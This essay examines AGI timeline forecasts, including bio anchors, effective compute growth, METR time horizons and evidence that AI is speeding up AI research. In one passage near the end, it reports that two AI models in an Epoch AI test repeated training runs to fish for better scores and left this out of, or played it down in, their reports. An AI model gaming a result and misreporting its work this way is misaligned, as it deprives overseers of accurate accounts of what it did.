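Cotra's model doesn't account for AI speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson added this effect in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He measured progress in effective compute, which includes the gain from better algorithms. He guessed that training an AI that can do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value.

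If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, this would take ten years. But an AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work can also help design chips and algorithms, so growth speeds up along the way. Davidson simulated this with a model from economics in which more research makes technology improve faster, but further improvements become harder to find.

According to Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten), the feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Alexander still considers 2043 rather late, but AI's help with research had barely begun to have an effect when he wrote, so he concludes that the forecasts must have gone wrong somewhere else.

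### How fast did effective compute grow?

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. The physical computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms had made each operation about three times as useful each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, had grown 10.7-fold a year.

Alexander uses 3.6 both for the measured growth of physical computation and for how many times better Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get each year, which would have to mean effective compute. Cotra's forecast doesn't have a single growth rate. From 2025 onwards, spending grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, computation per dollar by 1.3 and algorithmic efficiency by about 1.3, for a combined factor of roughly 2.5 before any of the limits apply. Crox says that AI's inputs have grown five times faster than Davidson estimated, which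 also suggests a larger gap than the threefold one between 3.6 and 10.7.

The choice matters a great deal over the distance that Alexander has in mind, which is about twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed is

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Source of the figure | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Cotra's assumptions from 2025 | 30 |
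| 3.6 | Alexander's figure for what forecasters expected | 22 |
| 10.7 | Crox's figure, from Epoch AI's data | 12 |

Counting from 2020, these rates give 2050, 2042 and 2032. The slowest rate comes closest to Cotra's median of 2052, although her model assumes faster growth before 2025 and limits on growth later.

Cotra's forecast of physical computation was very accurate up to 2025. She projected a $1 billion training run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. Alexander rightly calls this impressive, since in 2020 the most expensive training run in a published paper had cost about $1 million.

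Nearly all the forecast error by 2025 therefore came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Over five years, an efficiency gain of 1.3x a year multiplies effective compute by about 4, while 3x a year multiplies it by about 240.

When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the model predicted AGI around 2030. This date reflects both the corrected, faster growth rate and Crox's estimate that AI could already do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, which implied that AGI would need less training compute than Davidson had assumed.

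### Why was algorithmic progress so hard to predict?

Cotra relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. It found that training an image classifier as good as AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

Cotra then assumed a slower rate of progress. AlexNet's test was a narrow task with a clear score, and many researchers had tried to do it more efficiently. Nobody could directly measure the computation needed to train a transformative model, and reducing it might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Progress turned out to be faster, though it was reasonable to expect slower progress on such a broad task.

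The AlexNet study measured progress on a task that networks could already do in 2012, and much of the easy improvement may have come early. Later research found that algorithms improve more slowly at easy tasks than at ones near the limit of what AI can do, and that the rate can differ by a factor of ten. Christiano found something similar in chess, where better algorithms were worth only a factor of 50 at the 1995 level but were essential for reaching the 2015 level. So there was some evidence of the problem before the data came in, but few people drew this conclusion from it.

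Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. He mainly objected that the forecast depended on Moore's law, which Alexander thinks turned out not to matter much, but he also pointed out that there was little evidence for the algorithmic trend.

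With two more years of data than Cotra had, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also criticised her model for using single values for important rates. Cotra gave the requirement a range of many orders of magnitude, but used one path for the price of computation and one rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor. If she had also given algorithmic progress a range, the model would have put more probability on early dates. Instead, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

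### Two different horizons

Alexander also judges Cotra's anchors against METR's measurements of AI systems. By early 2026, METR had found that AI could complete many tasks that take people hours. Alexander concludes that this rules out the short-horizon anchor, since AI can already do tasks lasting seconds and we don't have AGI.

This confuses two quantities. Cotra's training horizon is how much experience a model needs during training to get one useful learning signal. METR's task time horizon is the length of task that a finished model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model that learned mostly from signals that come every second could still write a program that takes a person all day, just as someone who has learned to write good sentences may be able to write a long letter.

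METR's results could even support a short training horizon. Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next token, and much of what they learn seems to carry over to long tasks. The evidence is mixed, because companies now also train models on whole tasks, where a single reward may come only after hours of work. But success at longer tasks doesn't by itself show that a model needed long training horizons.

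To test the short-horizon anchor, we need to know whether anyone has used enough effective compute. The largest training runs of 2026 may have used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, matching those runs with 2020 methods would take about 700 times as much compute, or 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a tenth of the anchor's median of 10³¹ FLOP, so the anchor could still be right.

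By the same calculation, current models exceed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ by a factor of about 100. The lifetime anchor therefore looks too low, if the efficiency estimate applies to the abilities AGI needs. If efficiency had improved at the 1.3-fold rate Cotra expected, current models would not have reached 10²⁸.

### Does a near miss vindicate the anchors?

Alexander thinks that correcting one parameter, algorithmic progress, would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to what people now expect. Cotra also assumed that AI would keep improving as companies used more computation, without a completely new approach. Many people disagreed at the time, but this has largely been true since 2020.

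Agreement with current opinion doesn't show that a forecast is correct. AGI hasn't arrived by most definitions, so we still don't know how much training compute it needs. The data from 2020 to 2025 test the model's projections of available compute, which don't depend on biology, so someone who had picked 10³⁴ FLOP at random and used the same trends would have done just as well.

Alexander suggests the anchors may have worked as intended, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel out and leave an average near the most plausible one. He admits this could also have been luck. Cotra gave the medium-horizon anchor the most weight, so an average near it isn't independent evidence for it.

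The fast growth in effective compute also makes it harder to tell from the date AGI arrives alone which anchor was right. The short-horizon and evolution anchors differ by ten orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would take 25 years to get from one to the other, but at a factor of 10.7 a year it would take less than ten. At the faster rate, a forecaster could be wrong about the compute requirement by a factor of a million and still get the date right to within about six years.

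The model can also support quite different opinions, depending on the inputs. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. A critic answered that if the same method can give either 2030 or 2050, people may be choosing inputs that match what they already believe. Kokotajlo replied that his experiments with the model had changed his mind, though he agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions.

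The next few years will be a better test of the forecasts as a whole. Cotra gave transformative AI about a 10% chance by 2031, and Cannell gave AGI about 75% by 2032. If we ignore the differences in date and definition, Cannell gave 7.5 times as much probability as Cotra to AGI arriving by then, and Cotra gave 3.6 times as much as Cannell to it not arriving. Neither outcome would prove either model right, because a model can get the date right for the wrong reasons.

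## What should brain comparisons change in a forecast made today?

Moravec and Kurzweil treated the brain's computation as a target that hardware had yet to reach. If Carlsmith's main range is right, hardware has now passed it. A cluster of 200,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed performs 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is 1,600 times the top of that range. The largest training runs probably use more computation than a brain does in a human lifetime.

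If enough computation for AGI is already affordable, the date of AGI depends less on hardware than on when someone finds a good enough learning method and can give it suitable data and experience. This makes the date harder to predict, because the price of computation falls fairly steadily, while discoveries come at irregular times. AGI could arrive next year if the missing method is a small change to current ones, or in 2070 if nobody has the right idea for decades.

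More hardware would still help. Researchers find new methods largely by trial and error, and every trial takes computation. A company with ten times as many chips can test more ideas, or make do with a less efficient method.

### The compute overhang

If brain-level computation is affordable, many copies of an AGI could run soon after the first one is built. Forecasters call this a compute overhang, meaning that people already have far more hardware than one AGI needs when they first learn how to build AGI. The number of copies depends on how much compute each one needs to run.

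| Running compute of one AGI | Copies on 200,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 16 million |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 160,000 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,600 |
| 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (a seven-layer network for each neuron) | None |

We can also estimate the overhang without estimating the brain's computation. By the earlier figures, training one of the largest 2026 models takes about six million times as much computation as running one copy for a working year at the speed of human thought. A cluster that trains the model in three months could run about 23 million copies for the following year. If the model needs 100 times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the cluster could do the work of about 230,000 people, still a very large workforce.

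These copies would still need time to make progress. A million AI chemists would have to wait for their reactions to finish, and a million AI researchers would run on chips that their experiments also need.

### What can we learn from failure so far?

We can still use biology to suggest a range for the training compute that AGI needs. Suppose we think the requirement is between 10²⁴ FLOP, about what a brain uses in one human lifetime, and 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's figure for evolution, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Each of the 17 orders of magnitude then has a probability of about 6%.

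Companies have now trained models with about 10²⁷ FLOP and, by most definitions, don't have AGI. If we rule out everything below 10²⁷, 14 orders of magnitude remain, and each has a probability of 1/14. In general, if we start with n orders of magnitude and rule out the first j, then

probability that the next k are enough = k ÷ (n − j)

The failure of smaller training runs has changed the forecast very little. The three orders of magnitude from 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ had a probability of 3/17, or 18%, before the update and now have 3/14, or 21%.

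The ceiling matters much more. If we were sure that 10³³ FLOP would be enough, only six orders of magnitude would remain, and there would be a 50% chance that the next three are enough. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Crox calculated, we would cover those three in about three years.

Algorithmic progress complicates this, because the FLOP required depends on the methods used. Cotra's anchors assume 2020 methods. With those methods, matching the largest 2026 models might take about 10³⁰ FLOP, so perhaps we should rule out all requirements below that instead.

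| Highest possible requirement (FLOP) | Next three orders of magnitude, after ruling out less than 10²⁷ | Next three orders of magnitude, after ruling out less than 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴¹ | 21% | 27% |
| 10³⁷ | 30% | 43% |
| 10³³ | 50% | 100% |

The 100% follows from assuming that AGI could not require more than 10³³ FLOP. Nobody knows whether that assumption is true, so the 100% doesn't mean that AGI is certain within a few years.

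Another method might also succeed with the same amount of computation that one method failed with. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that nobody would have succeeded by now even if less than 10²⁷ FLOP were enough. We should keep 30% of our original weight on those three orders of magnitude. With the highest ceiling, the next three orders of magnitude would have a probability of 3 ÷ 14.9, or 20%, and there would be a 6% chance that AGI needs a better method or better data but no more computation.

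The calculation also depends on what counts as AGI. Anyone who agrees with Jensen Huang that AGI arrived in September 2026 should conclude that about 10²⁷ FLOP was enough. A machine that beats top experts at every cognitive task should need more compute than one that only does ordinary office work.

### How long a task can AI complete?

Many forecasters now pay more attention to measurements of AI systems than to biological anchors. The best-known measurement is METR's task time horizon. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to models' successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. The curve has roughly the form

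p(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the time the task takes a skilled person and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is the time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have reached up to 27 hours. If this trend continued, models would reach 1,840 hours, a working year, in about September 2028.

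The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate, an error that large would move the 2028 date by only about four months. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

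A more serious problem is that real work is messier than a test. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
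|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we put these figures into the formula above, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, the 50% time horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year in late 2030, about two years later than on METR's trend.

Naam's criticism is mainly about the horizon for 80% success, which matters more to someone who wants to rely on an agent. By the same calculation, that horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates to tasks much shorter than any in the table, but it fits Naam's claim that reliability is improving more slowly. OpenAI's agents also succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished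 models.

Tasks that require judgement are harder still. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

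### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Some forecasters think the most important measurement is how much AI speeds up its own development, because faster research would bring the remaining abilities sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

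If effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year and its growth then became twice as fast, it would grow about 114-fold (10.7 × 10.7) each year. A thousandfold increase would take about a year and a half instead of three years.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for lasting acceleration is stronger when we include Anthropic's unreleased models.

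Progress can speed up for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began to improve faster around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It adds that there may not have been the same acceleration on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60% of a team with agents does as much work as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the team's work by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

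Making everyone 1.7 times as productive should speed up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research also depends on computation for experiments, which agents don't provide. The 1.7 figure may also be too high, since people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

### A sudden improvement in prediction

Time horizons measure what finished models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI also published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. It gives each model's log-perplexity on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the same as the loss in the scaling formula given earlier, so lower is better.

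GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that scored 0.76.

Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects new abilities to emerge at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, though it doesn't know what they will be. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about three years at the old rate but only five or six months at the new one.

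Most of this acceleration probably doesn't come from AI doing research. OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to automation. gw (2026) gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and used two years of accumulated research and spare computation all at once. If so, the rate should fall again once OpenAI has caught up.

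The measurements could also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve may be an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little text to test on. Pretraining loss also doesn't capture a lot of progress. GPT-5.2 predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but new training methods had taught GPT-5.2 to reason through much harder problems.

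### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Mathematics shows how quickly AI abilities can change. In July 2026, several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after none had solved its hardest problem. In the autumn, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

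The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects something similar to happen in AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) acknowledges Ord's objection that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions in mathematics. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly care whether a method works, not whether it leads to a deeper theory.

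Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers knew about attention, the transformer's central idea, before the transformer paper came out in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If many useful methods are combinations of known ideas, a system that knows all the ideas and never gets tired could find those methods quickly. OpenAI similarly thinks AI could conceivably produce a wave of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

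AI research is harder to check than mathematics, though. A computer can verify a proof with near certainty, but a new training method may look better than an old one by luck, or work only on small models. Each test can also require expensive computation.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI could invent a training method. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper's method, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper, 3,000 hours each on graphics chips to find an equally good method.

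Fable didn't improve on the starting method. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but its method made training slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. The improvement seemed to come from copying older methods.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to get a better score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its report. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its report. People had to read the models' work to find this problem, whereas a proof checker would reject an argument that only looked right.

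GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, did best by partly rebuilding the published method, but it still didn't match the original result. This suggests that the models struggled both to think of ideas and to carry them out. This is only one task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. Still, the result is more direct evidence about AI research than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is.

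### From speed-ups to dates

The AI Futures Project tries to turn such evidence into dates. Nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, so in August 2026 the group added coding uplift and revenue to its model as alternatives to METR's time horizons.

Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI. If uplift is 1, AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

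months until replacement = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

where u is the uplift today and U is the uplift at which a company would sooner lose its programmers than its AI. Kokotajlo's estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which is the spring of 2028. The full model also allows for changes in the supply of computation and for AI speeding up research.

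The group compares a leading company's revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain. The group then guesses how much a company would earn once its AI could replace programmers. Revenue is a less direct measure because it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

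METR's report on Anthropic surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now predict when AI will reach "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would do better with AIs as its only researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

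| Method | Predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |

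The dates are close together but not independent. Most depend on information from Anthropic, and the earliest assumes METR's central estimate is right. If the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, the model should keep a slower set of simulations. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made mistakes. None of these methods uses an estimate of the brain's computation.

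### Why do forecasters still disagree?

Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Before METR's report, Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030.

Patel's views have changed about as much. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful in ordinary jobs. But if AI becomes good enough at AI research, it could help find the missing methods.

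Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that someone could build a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Mowshowitz is more cautious in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, where he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report after failing to change their minds earlier. Several of these forecasters are responding to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

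Cotra, who now works at METR, found in August that AI was reaching the milestones in her ten predictions for 2026 about 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that this didn't automatically make her expect an earlier intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. She had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI. Progress was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, but only roughly on track in logistics, such as planning a party.

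The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The two agreed that this wasn't a huge difference. Part of the gap between 2040 and other forecasts may come from how people define full automation. If it includes physical work, it requires capable robots, and Erdil expects robots in 2027 to do only simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed.

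Naam doubts that AGI is close because the measured horizons for real work are much shorter than the ones in forecasts. Dettmers expects hardware to stop improving, and Landgrebe and Smith think AGI is impossible. Naam could change his mind if agents became reliable at long research tasks, and Dettmers could change his if computation kept getting cheaper, but neither result would answer Landgrebe and Smith's argument that machines can never model human intelligence.

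Byrnes expects AGI to come from a more brain-like method that researchers have yet to discover. If he is right, METR's trends may be of little use for predicting when AGI will arrive, because they measure progress with a different kind of AI. Brain comparisons would be more useful for predicting what happens afterwards. If the new method learned as efficiently as a person and could run on one gaming card, many groups could afford to train an AGI, and the compute overhang would be enormous.
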